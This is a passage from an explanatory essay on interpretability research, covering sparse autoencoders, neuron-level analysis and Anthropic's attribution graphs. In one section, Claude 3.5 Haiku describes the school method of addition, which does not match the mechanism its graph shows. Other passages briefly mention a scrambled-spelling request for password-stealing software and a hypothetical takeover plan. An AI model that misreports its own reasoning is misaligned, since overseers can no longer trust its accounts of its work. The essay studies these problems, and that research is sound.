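The network can clean up most of this by subtracting 0.31 from every reading and replacing negative results with zero. If only feature 1 is on, the cleaned readings are 0.69 for feature 1 and zero for the rest. The network also identifies the right features when 1 and 2 are both on. But when 1 and 3 are both on, their readings fall to zero and feature 2 reads 0.31 even though it is off. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, an introduction for general readers, gives a similar example, in which a network that represents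 "dog" and "heart" at the same time might read them as "apple".

The arrangement is worth the errors if features rarely occur together. If each of the five features is on in one input out of a hundred, independently of the others, a bad pair occurs about once in 2,000 inputs. If each is on half the time, bad pairs alone account for about one input in six. Superposition therefore suits rare features, and most things people write about appear in only a small fraction of sentences.

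Larger networks have room for many more features. In a space of 10,000 dimensions, two random directions typically interfere by only about 0.01, so a network could store far more than 10,000 features with little confusion.

In the table, neuron A is positive for features 1, 2 and 5 and negative for 3 and 4. Someone who studied only this neuron would find it polysemantic, responding to features with no common theme, because the network represents features as directions across neurons. If large networks work like this, researchers need to recover the directions before they can trace what a network does.

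### Training a second network to find the features

A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that tries to do this. It takes a list of activations, x, from the model and rewrites it as a combination of a few directions from a long list. The computer first calculates how strongly each feature is present, then adds up the directions in those proportions to rebuild x:

fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

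Here fᵢ is the strength of feature i, dᵢ is its direction and c is a constant starting point. The weights eᵢ and bᵢ determine when the feature becomes active. Training adjusts all of these except the strengths, which the computer calculates afresh for each x, to make the following loss as small as possible:

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term measures how badly the autoencoder rebuilt the activations. The second penalizes the use of features, and researchers set the size of this penalty with λ. They also keep every direction at a fixed length, since otherwise training could avoid the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions long.

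Suppose an autoencoder has learned the five directions above, with c at zero and λ at 0.1. When only feature 1 is on, the activations are (1, 0). The autoencoder could rebuild them exactly from feature 1 at strength 1, for a loss of 0.1, or from features 2 and 5 at strength 1.62 each, for a loss of 0.32, so the penalty favours the correct answer. When features 1 and 3 are both on, the activations are (0.19, 0.59). The correct answer now has a loss of 0.2, but feature 2 at strength 0.62 gives exactly the same activations with a loss of only 0.06. The loss favours a short description, which is usually but not always the one the model uses. Such coincidences are much more likely in two dimensions than in a large model.

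In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. They found features for Arabic script, DNA sequences and other recognisable kinds of text. A rater gave samples of neurons and features a score out of 14 for how clearly they could be interpreted. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it, while the median feature scored 12.

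In 2024, Anthropic scaled the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models, and extracted millions of features. One feature responded to pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge and to its name in several languages. When the researchers forced this feature's activation far above normal, the model described itself as the bridge. Interventions like this are better evidence than a good label because they show that the feature affects the output.

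A transcoder is a variation on the same idea. An autoencoder rebuilds the activations it receives, while a transcoder receives the input of an MLP block and learns to predict the block's output:

loss = |MLP(x) − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

Transcoders are useful for tracing because they can replace an MLP block. An autoencoder's features describe what is present before or after the block, but the block's own neurons still compute one from the other. When a transcoder replaces the block, the path from one feature to the next runs through a small number of readable units. Researchers can then calculate how much each feature contributed to later ones, which is how they build attribution graphs.

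### Why many researchers lost confidence in features

The features of large models were less tidy than the early examples. *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that a feature labelled "God" might activate on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or on text with no apparent connection. Different teams also found different features in the same model, partly because they made different choices, such as how many features to use. A small autoencoder may have one feature for a subject that a larger one divides into twenty, and it isn't obvious that the model itself uses either set.

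Anything an autoencoder or transcoder fails to reconstruct is also missing from the trace, even though the model may be using it. A readable feature isn't always something the model learned, since autoencoders have also found readable features in networks with random weights.

*The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* questions the method's assumption that a network's computation breaks down into atoms that each stand for one interpretable feature. The adding network gives a reason to take this doubt seriously. It represents numbers as points on circles, where adding one always means turning by the same angle, and a list of separate features for 3, 4 and 5 would miss that pattern.

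Google DeepMind's interpretability team published the most influential practical test of sparse autoencoders in March 2025. The team compared them with a linear probe for detecting harmful intent in users' messages, including attempts to trick the model that differed from those in the training examples. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the model's activations, with weights learned from labelled examples. The probe was nearly perfect, including on the unfamiliar messages. A detector based on a single autoencoder feature didn't fit even the training examples well. Detectors that combined about twenty features did well on familiar kinds of message but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. The team decided to give research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

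This is strong evidence that the features missed or distorted some of the information, because the probe detected it in the same activations. It is weaker evidence about how well the features explain the model. A probe needs someone to decide what to look for and collect examples, while an autoencoder produces a list of features without anyone specifying harm as a target. An auditor who doesn't know what is wrong with a model may still find that list useful.

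Steering, which means changing activations to push the output in a chosen direction, led to a similar dispute. *AxBench* (2025) compared steering methods and found that even simple ones outperformed sparse autoencoders. A later paper, *Steering LLMs? Actually, Sparse Autoencoders can outperform simple baselines*, disputed this. That result makes it harder to claim that autoencoders always do worse, but a method that does better only in some set-ups isn't obviously finding the model's basic units.

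### Dividing up the weights

Autoencoders describe activations, which are the results of computation. The weights do the computing, so some researchers have tried to break those into meaningful pieces instead. Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, developed a version of this in *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition* (2025). It works as follows:

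1. Write each table of weights as a sum of simple pieces. Each piece reads one direction from the incoming activations and adds one direction to the outgoing ones. The pieces start out random, and training makes them add up to the original table.
2. For every input, have a small auxiliary network estimate each piece's importance on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. Multiply each piece by a random number between its importance and 1. A piece with importance 1 stays as it is, while one with importance 0 can shrink by any amount.
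4. Run the network with these altered weights, and penalise any difference from its original output.
5. Penalise the total importance as well, so that each input relies on as few pieces as possible.

Step 3 performs many ablations during training. If the output stays the same no matter how much the supposedly unimportant pieces shrink, the network didn't need them for that input.

In the hand-traced network, for example, the first table of weights has two identical rows because h1 and h2 both receive x1 + x2. One piece can reproduce the entire table by adding the inputs and sending the sum to both neurons. Using a separate piece for each neuron would also work, but the input (1, 1) would then need two pieces, so the penalty in step 5 favours the single piece. This piece represents a step that both neurons share, which someone studying the neurons separately might miss.

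In 2025, Bushnaq and colleagues tested the method on toy networks whose mechanisms they already knew, and it recovered those mechanisms. In May 2026, they applied it to full language models in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. The method has an advantage over autoencoders because its pieces have to add up to the model's own weights. But it splits a mechanism that spans several tables of weights into several pieces, so someone still has to group them and work out what each group means.

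### Cammarata's case for returning to neurons

Cammarata had helped find the cat-and-car neuron and run OpenAI's labelling project, but by 2026 he was working at Goodfire and had changed his mind about both. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October, he argued that researchers had misread the early evidence for superposition and could study neurons directly after all. The essay is about 26,000 words long, and he calls it informal and a working hypothesis.

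He began with neuron 55, looking again at the pictures of cats and cars for a single feature they might share, and decided that the neuron detects a V shape. A cat's face narrows towards the chin, and a car seen at an angle narrows towards one corner. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds that the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes inhibit it. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron doesn't respond to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

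Those extra images matter more than the original insight, because a clever person can usually find something in common among unrelated things. *The Beauty of Something Grown* makes up a neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit and insulin, then suggests that all of them are manufactured in Italy. The V shape is a better explanation because it also covers pool tables and excludes snails. Still, Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to say that the neuron does detect cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature. Someone tracing the network would need to know about the cats, the cars and the V shape.

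Cammarata blames most of the other messy neurons in InceptionV1 on the network's design. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. He retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with later improvements to the architecture, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The neurons in the smallest versions covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, where a larger network had a neuron for each kind. If networks combined unrelated things in one neuron when they ran out of neurons, the smallest versions should have been the most tangled, but they were not.

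This is the strongest part of his argument, because he changed the suspected cause and the mess went away. It shows that InceptionV1's last layer didn't have to be messy at that size. It is weaker evidence about language models, which have to handle a far wider range of subjects than an image classifier.

### Recursive generalization

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron learns to respond to one thing early in training, then to something related, then to something related to that. One neuron in a language model first responded to the letters "iy", then also to "diy", and later to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The neuron's training history connects these three responses, though someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic.

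The idea that neurons grow by branching makes a different prediction from superposition. If a network packs together things that rarely occur at the same time, almost any combination would work, so knowing one of a neuron's meanings shouldn't help you guess the others. If neurons grow by branching, their meanings should be related. Cammarata retrained the original InceptionV1, followed the least legible neurons he could find as it trained, and reports that they spread to things related to what they already responded to.

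He also describes a language-model neuron that responded mostly to "pr", but also to some Bengali text and to web addresses in Base64, a code that turns data into strings of letters and digits. The mixture looked arbitrary until he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, and found "pr" words in both. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi quotes this passage and finds much of the essay persuasive, but thinks the excitement about it went too far.

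A connected history doesn't always make a neuron easier to use in a trace. If the record shows that the "iy" neuron was active, the reader still has to find out which of its branches the input matched, although this takes less work than searching an arbitrary list.

### The language-model audit

Cammarata's most widely repeated figures come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, one of Alibaba's open models. He estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have a single main job, though many of these also respond to a few closely related things. About 7% do two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

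A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and each sign is called a pole. The neurons in the hand-traced network have only one pole because their activations never go below zero. In most recent language models, each neuron calculates two weighted sums. It sets the first to nearly zero if it is negative, then multiplies it by the second. For example, if the first sum is 3, the activation is about 6 when the second is 2 and about −6 when the second is −2. The neuron adds a fixed pattern to the residual stream when its activation is positive and subtracts it when its activation is negative, so the two poles can occur on different text and have opposite effects.

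Counting poles makes the result look better than counting neurons would. If each pole had a 90% chance of having only one job, independently of the other, both poles would meet that standard in only 81% of neurons, and many of those neurons would still have a different job at each pole. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, each with two poles, so the 2–4% of poles that Cammarata doesn't understand amounts to roughly 65,000 to 130,000.

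News reports often compared the 90% with the 1.7% from 2023, but thezvi points out that the two figures aren't directly comparable. The table shows how much changed between them.

| Count | Model | What was counted | What had to be true | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | GPT-2 XL | All neurons | Predictions from a description correlate above 0.7 with the real activations | 1.7% |
| Cammarata, 2026 | GPT-2 XL | 500 random neurons | The neuron has one main meaning | About 70% |
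| Cammarata, 2026 | Qwen3-32B | Poles | The pole has one main job | About 90% |

Both figures reported by Hindustan Times are for GPT-2 XL, so the jump from 1.7% to 70% must come from better tools and an easier standard, not from newer models being cleaner. The published figures don't show how much each contributed. A neuron can have one main meaning and still fail the 2023 test, which required a description good enough to predict the neuron's activity from token to token.

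Cammarata acknowledges that the figures are rough, since the share depends on what the auditor counts as one thing and how weak an activation they consider. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to sea voyages in general and to steam engines. When he studied some sets more closely and looked only at strong activations, about 97% of the neurons weren't arbitrary mixtures, but he warns that these samples were small. He included an overall score only because early readers felt lost without one.

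Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the answer, because its tools are worth more if networks are readable. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* puts the company's valuation in February 2026 at $1.25 billion. But its commercial interest doesn't depend on neurons being the right unit. Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net* promotes Goodfire's earlier "breakthrough results" with sparse autoencoders, a method the new essay treats as mostly unnecessary.

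### Tests of the neuron claim

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to the essay, in November 2026. They first examined how many neurons matter at a time in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. When they set the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations to zero in each forward pass, the model's error in predicting text rose by only 2.9%.

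They then traced what drives each neuron and what its output affects, and grouped the results into modes, or distinct jobs. Most neurons had only one mode, or one with far more effect than the others. For example, a neuron for Colorado had a rare second mode for tornadoes. They also accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

Finally, AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons. Using a description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because a description that mentions Colorado will separate a passage about Denver from a random recipe even if the neuron also responds to Utah. In a harder test, the researchers removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description, which repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. The descriptions therefore predict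 a neuron's strong activations well enough to preserve much of their effect.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, checked the sparsity result on 23 open models. The companion paper had left one set of neurons out of its count, the shared expert that processes every token. With those included, the model that Goodfire tested kept about 18% of its active neurons, more than twice the published share. A better way of choosing which neurons to keep brought this down to 12%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. A readable trace could still be very long. The reply doesn't test the claim that 90% of poles have one job, which inneratom-ai plans to do separately.

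Other groups have found evidence for using neurons as the units of analysis, independently of Goodfire's work. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a set of units as autoencoder features, which removes one of the main reasons for preferring features. They built circuits from about 100 neurons.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, is active both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It looks polysemantic if we consider only its inputs, but in both cases it adds "John" to the output. In the sampled cases, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the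 time or less. This is encouraging for explaining a single output, because the explanation depends on the neuron's effect on that occasion.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, the same researchers used neurons to detect harmful text. This generally worked better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons share some of the practical weakness that Google DeepMind found in autoencoder features, but finding them doesn't require a second network. For steering, neurons worked about as well as trained methods.

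### What a readable neuron leaves unexplained

IBTimes UK reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called Cammarata's essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely, and that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic. Cammarata concedes in a footnote that the share depends on the definition, so this objection seems right about the 90% figure. It applies less to the tests by Tigges and colleagues, which measure how well a description predicts a neuron's behavior, whether or not one calls the neuron polysemantic.

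Nanda also worries that the descriptions are incomplete. His example, reported by Hindustan Times, is a neuron for pointed objects that could form part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a representation of socks. The example is deliberately absurd, but what a neuron usually does is a poor guide to what it does in rare combinations, and an auditor looking for dangerous behaviour may care most about those. Focusing on strong activations makes this worse, because the descriptions are least reliable when a neuron is only slightly active.

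Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, quotes two harsher judgements. Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay is little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. His first point was fairer in October, before the November papers tested parts of the hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals.

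Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. In the hand-traced network, "active only when both inputs are on" is a correct label for h2 whether its output weight is −2 or −1. Someone could therefore label both neurons correctly and still not know which function the network computes. Cammarata expects each label to make the surrounding connections easier to work out, as in a crossword. According to Head Topics, Nanda thinks researchers still have to explain how the neurons connect to form circuits.

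## Tracing one output of a large language model

In March 2025, Anthropic published circuit tracing, a method for working out how features connect when a language model chooses a single token. The method produces attribution graphs, which are diagrams of which features influenced which others, and how much, on one input. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure and tests it mostly on a research model with 18 layers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

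### Building a readable copy of the model

The procedure starts by replacing the model's MLP blocks with transcoders. Anthropic trained cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can help approximate the outputs of the MLP blocks at that layer and all later ones.

Cross-layer transcoders make the graphs shorter. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built with ordinary transcoders contains a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. In the cross-layer version, features in the first layer replace that whole path. But the longer path may be closer to what the model does. The shorter graph hides an interaction that Ameisen and colleagues observed, in which Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature and the two kinds then strengthened each other from layer to layer.

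The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, but an average of only 88 were active at each token. The largest for Haiku had 30 million, with an average of 235 active at each token. In both cases, few enough features were active for people to look at them.

Researchers call the model with transcoders in place of its MLP blocks a replacement model. It can run on its own, but each transcoder's output differs slightly from that of the MLP block it imitates, and these errors build up from layer to layer. In a test on varied text, the best replacement for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original 50% of the time. The test left out tokens the original got wrong and tokens it predicted with high confidence, so the figure applies to fairly hard cases rather than ordinary text.

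A model that disagrees with the original so often would be a poor basis for explaining any particular output. Ameisen and colleagues therefore make two corrections for each prompt they study. They run the original model, record the difference between each MLP block's real output and the transcoder's imitation, and add that difference back as a fixed error term. They also freeze the attention patterns, meaning that each head gives every token the same share as in the original run. (They freeze the factors that rescale the residual stream as well.)

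The corrected version, called the local replacement model, gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. It would do so even if the transcoders were useless, because the error terms would then supply everything. The match is therefore not evidence for the explanation, and it matters a great deal how much the error terms contribute.

### Working out the connections

With attention frozen, the direct influence of one feature on a later one is a single multiplication:

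A = a · w

Here a is the activation of the first feature and w is the effective weight between the two. The hand-traced network has edges of the same kind. On the input (1, 1), h1 is 2 and its weight is 1, so its edge to the output is 2. The neuron h2 is 1 and its weight is −2, so its edge is −2. On (1, 0), the edge from h2 is zero because h2 is inactive, even though its weight is still −2.

In a transformer, w depends on how well the pattern that one feature adds to the residual stream matches the pattern that the other feature reads. Suppose the stream has only two numbers. The first feature adds (2, 1) for each unit of its activation, and the second multiplies the two numbers by 0.5 and −0.2 and adds the results. Then w is 2 × 0.5 + 1 × (−0.2) = 0.8. If the first feature's activation is 3, the edge is 3 × 0.8 = 2.4.

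If the features are at different tokens, the information has to pass through an attention head. A head that gives the first token a share of 0.5, and otherwise copies the pattern unchanged, would halve the edge to 1.2. Real heads also transform what they copy, and there are usually many routes, so the computer adds up the contributions from all of them. Freezing attention makes this possible, because in a normal run changing the first feature could also change the head's share, and w wouldn't be a fixed number.

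The edges leading into a feature add up to its total input before the threshold is applied, so they account for its whole activation. But some of those edges start at error terms, which have no edges leading into them, so the trace ends there.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To find the important ones, the computer divides the size of each edge, ignoring its sign, by the total size of all edges entering the same node. It then multiplies these shares along every path to the output and adds up the products. On the input (1, 1), h1 and h2 would each get half of the influence. If the computer kept the signs, their contributions would cancel and both neurons would look unimportant.

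The default setting keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output. This typically leaves one in 10 nodes and one in 500 edges, which can still be hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

People then group the remaining features by hand. For example, the 18-layer model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three of the active features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts. Only the word's first letter mattered for this prompt, so the researchers treated the three as one unit. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping but found no method that covered all the cases they needed. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) has since automated part of it.

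The final step is to test the graph on the original model by changing a group of features and rerunning the model. The researchers usually set the group to the negative of its normal value instead of to zero, because they suspect the features capture only part of the mechanism. They keep attention frozen in many of these tests too. The features directly downstream are then almost mathematically guaranteed to change as the graph predicts, so the informative results are the effects further along and, above all, the effect on the output.

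### Finding a capital in two steps

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this by first identifying the state as Texas and then finding the capital of Texas. It could also produce the same output by using a link between Dallas and Austin that it memorised from similar sentences in its training data.

In the graph that Lindsey and colleagues drew, the main path runs as follows:

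1. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas.
2. Features for the word "capital" activate a group that the researchers labelled "say a capital", which favours the names of capitals in general.
3. The Texas group and the "say a capital" group both activate a "say Austin" group, which raises the score of "Austin".

The graph also contains direct connections from the Dallas features to the Austin features, so the model seems to use the two-step route and the memorised shortcut at the same time.

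The researchers then suppressed the groups in the real model. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas features but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" group weakened "say a capital" and left the Texas features largely unchanged. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

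In a more demanding test, Lindsey and colleagues traced the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features stood for California. They then ran the Dallas prompt again, suppressing the Texas features and activating the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". Swapping in places that aren't US states also worked, but some of these swaps needed a stronger intervention.

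A memorised link between Dallas and Austin can't explain "Sacramento", so the result is good evidence for a separate step from a state to its capital. The tests don't establish how much of the ordinary answer comes through Texas and how much through the shortcut. The feature groups are also only roughly labelled, since one of the Texas features responds mainly to text about law and government in Texas.

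### Adding 36 and 59

People usually learn to add 36 and 59 by adding the 6 and the 9, writing down 5, carrying 1, and then adding the tens. Haiku reaches 95 by a different method. Its graph for "calc: 36+59=" has two main routes that run side by side:

| Route | From the two numbers | Middle step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last digit | One ends in 6, the other in 9 | "Ends in 6 plus ends in 9" | The sum ends in 5 |
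| Rough size | One is near 36, the other near 60 | "Near 36 plus near 60" | The sum is near 92 |

Later features combine the two results. If "near 92" means anything from 88 to 97, for example, 95 is the only number in that range that ends in 5. Nothing in the graph corresponds to carrying a 1.

The middle steps work like entries in an addition table. The model needs something like them because it can't go from two separate numbers to "the sum is 5" in one step. A feature becomes active when a weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold. If a single feature were active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the contributions of those four numbers would total more than twice the threshold. The same four contributions also make up 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so at least one of those pairs would activate the feature too, although neither adds up to 5. The model avoids this problem by first using features for particular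 pairs.

Ameisen and colleagues tested the two routes separately. When they suppressed the features for the final 6, the last-digit route weakened, the rough-size route stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98, as would be expected if the last digit now came from 9 + 9. But when they suppressed the features for the final 9, the model answered 91, while 6 + 6 would suggest 92. The researchers warn against reading much into the exact numbers.

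The features for 6 + 9 were also active in text that contains no sums, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* where the model had to give the year. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the 6 + 9 features with features for 9 + 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, which shows that the model uses the same features to add in citations as it does in sums.

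The researchers also asked Haiku how it had got 95. It described the school method, including the carried 1. When the researchers traced the answer again with the longer prompt, they found the same kinds of feature as before. The description was right that 6 and 9 are added separately, but the rest didn't match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues point out that a model learns to add and learns to explain addition in separate ways. Training on text in which people explain the school method teaches it to write such explanations, even if it adds numbers differently.

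This makes the model's account poor evidence about its internal steps, but the graph isn't definitive either. Kantamneni and Tegmark had found evidence that language models represent numbers on a helix and add them with trigonometry, much as the network for addition modulo 113 does. The transcoder graph instead contains separate features for particular combinations of numbers. A joint report on later work by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues acknowledges that transcoders can "shatter" this sort of geometry, because they are trained to preserve information but not its shape. Ameisen and colleagues think the two descriptions, neither of which involves carrying, largely agree, with the features amounting to precise and rough versions of the helix method.

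### Choosing a rhyme in advance

Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the language model Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written the second line. Because language models write one token at a time, they had expected features for possible rhymes to become active only near the end of that line.

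Those features affected the middle of the line as well as the end. The "rabbit" features helped produce the word "like", and when the researchers suppressed them, the model ended the line with "habit" instead. In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers activated features for a chosen word, either "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. They found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always plan, or the transcoder has no feature for some of the words.

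Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen followed this up in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), they counted a case as planning only if the features predicted the word before the model wrote it and had a causal effect on that word. The causal condition matters because a model could represent a likely rhyme without using it. Their main result, as given in the title, is that this kind of planning appears as models get larger.

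### How much the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This estimate is subjective, because nobody has defined what counts as satisfying. The examples they published are successes, and they say that even these cover a small fraction of what the model was doing.

Some of the missing computation is in the error terms. The best transcoder for the 18-layer model failed to reproduce about 11.5% of the MLP blocks' output, and the best one for Haiku failed to reproduce 21.7%. Errors in early layers affect later ones, so the errors' share of the final output can be larger. One graph traces how the 18-layer model completed "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone". About 61% of the influence on that output led back to the words of the prompt through readable features, and the other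 39% began at error terms. With ordinary transcoders that had the same number of features, only 37% led back to the prompt.

The errors tend to be worst on unusual text. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for password-stealing software in a message with scrambled spelling and capital letters, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. This is a serious weakness for safety work because people who try to misuse a model often write strangely on purpose.

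A graph also leaves out features that were inactive, even when their inactivity was the reason for the output. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default when someone asks it a question, and features for well-known people suppress them. If someone asks about Michael Jordan, these features are off, so they don't appear in the graph. The researchers found this mechanism by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about a made-up person, Michael Batkin. This comparison works only if someone already suspects that a feature is missing.

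The labels researchers give to features can also be wrong. In the addition problem, the researchers could check every feature against all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. They found that a feature they had labelled "the sum ends in 5", based on examples of text, was actually the feature for 6 + 9. Researchers have no such complete check for a feature labelled "harmful request".

Features can also be too specific for the question someone wants to answer. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. A good deal of the explanation therefore comes from the way researchers group features by hand.

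Lindsey and colleagues say that an experienced person can often spot the key mechanisms in a graph within ten minutes and usually has the overall picture in one or two hours, not counting follow-up tests. Anthropic estimates the total at a few hours per circuit, for prompts of only tens of words. Each graph explains one token of output from a single run, so the graph for 36 + 59 doesn't directly give a rule for adding any two numbers.

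### Why attention looks where it does

The largest gap comes from freezing attention. The graph traces the information a frozen head moves from one token to another, but not why the head attended to the source token.

For some prompts, that choice is the whole explanation. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph traces this output to the earlier "Sally" in the text, but doesn't show why the model copied that word and not another. Ameisen and colleagues had the same problem with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options, but didn't show how the model picked the option that said 1945. They found many cases in which this omission made the graphs essentially useless.

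In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, published a way to fill part of this gap. An attention score measures how well the current token's query matches an earlier token's key, and both come from the residual stream. If the stream at each token is a sum of features, the score splits into one term for every pair of features:

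score = sum of (aᵢ · bⱼ · mᵢⱼ)

In this formula, aᵢ is the activation of a feature at the current token, bⱼ is the activation of a feature at the earlier token, and mᵢⱼ is how strongly the head matches the two features. The full formula also has terms for errors and constants. Suppose an "aunt" feature has an activation of 2 at the second "Aunt", a feature for "name of an aunt or uncle" has an activation of 3 at "Sally", and the head matches them with a strength of 0.5. That pair adds 2 × 0.5 × 3 = 3 to the score. A researcher can rank the pairs by the size of their contributions, just as one can rank the 69 parts of a score in *microgpt*.

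In the Sally example, Kamath and colleagues found that the important heads combined a general preference for names with a more specific one for the names of aunts and uncles. They reduced the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only where the chosen heads used them to compute attention. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. The experiment involved roughly 3–10% of the model's heads. They suspect so many were needed because later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending, much as the backup heads in GPT-2 do.

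For the multiple-choice question, the heads attended more to tokens with "correct answer" features. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed these features at option B and added them at A or C, the model's answer moved to that option. But error terms prevented them from tracing how the model had recognised 1945 as correct.

The researchers also used the method to trace how Haiku answers yes or no to whether a banana is yellow, and to whether a banana is red. Some heads responded when "banana" and the colour fitted together, and others responded when they didn't, whereas the researchers had expected the model to find the colour of a banana first and then compare it with the colour in the question. Swapping yellow features for red ones in the input to these heads changed the answer from yes to no. The same heads seemed to help when the model checked whether 18 + 5 is 23. The original kind of graph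 would have hidden most of this, because features at "banana" fed into the answer for both banana questions and the main difference was in which heads carried them.

Kamath and colleagues had to give up the transcoders to get these results. Information can travel between two transcoder features several layers apart through any combination of heads. In GPT-2 small, a route can use one of 12 heads in each layer or skip the layer, so five layers allow 13⁵ combinations, or 371,293. The researchers avoided this by training sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. As a result, the graph again includes the MLP blocks' computation, and an edge through an MLP block no longer has the same weight across inputs.

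The new method also explains attention scores rather than shares of attention. A head divides its attention among all the tokens, so "Sally" can get a large share because its own score is high or because the others are low. The numbers for the other tokens are available, but someone has to look through them by hand. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) approach the same problem by dividing the space in which a head compares queries with keys into a few interpretable components.

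### Open models and other kinds of network

Outsiders can't repeat the work on Haiku, because its weights aren't public. But in May 2025, Anthropic released software for making attribution graphs of open models, along with a way to view the graphs on Neuronpedia. According to *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), Anthropic first used the software to study Google's Gemma-2-2B and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B. A version for Qwen3-4B followed.

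People had made more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia by the time of the joint report by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire and two other groups. The Dallas result also appeared in Gemma-2-2B, a much weaker model than Haiku. Gemma's graph had Texas as an intermediate step alongside shortcuts from Dallas to Austin, so the two-step route is probably not peculiar to Anthropic's model.

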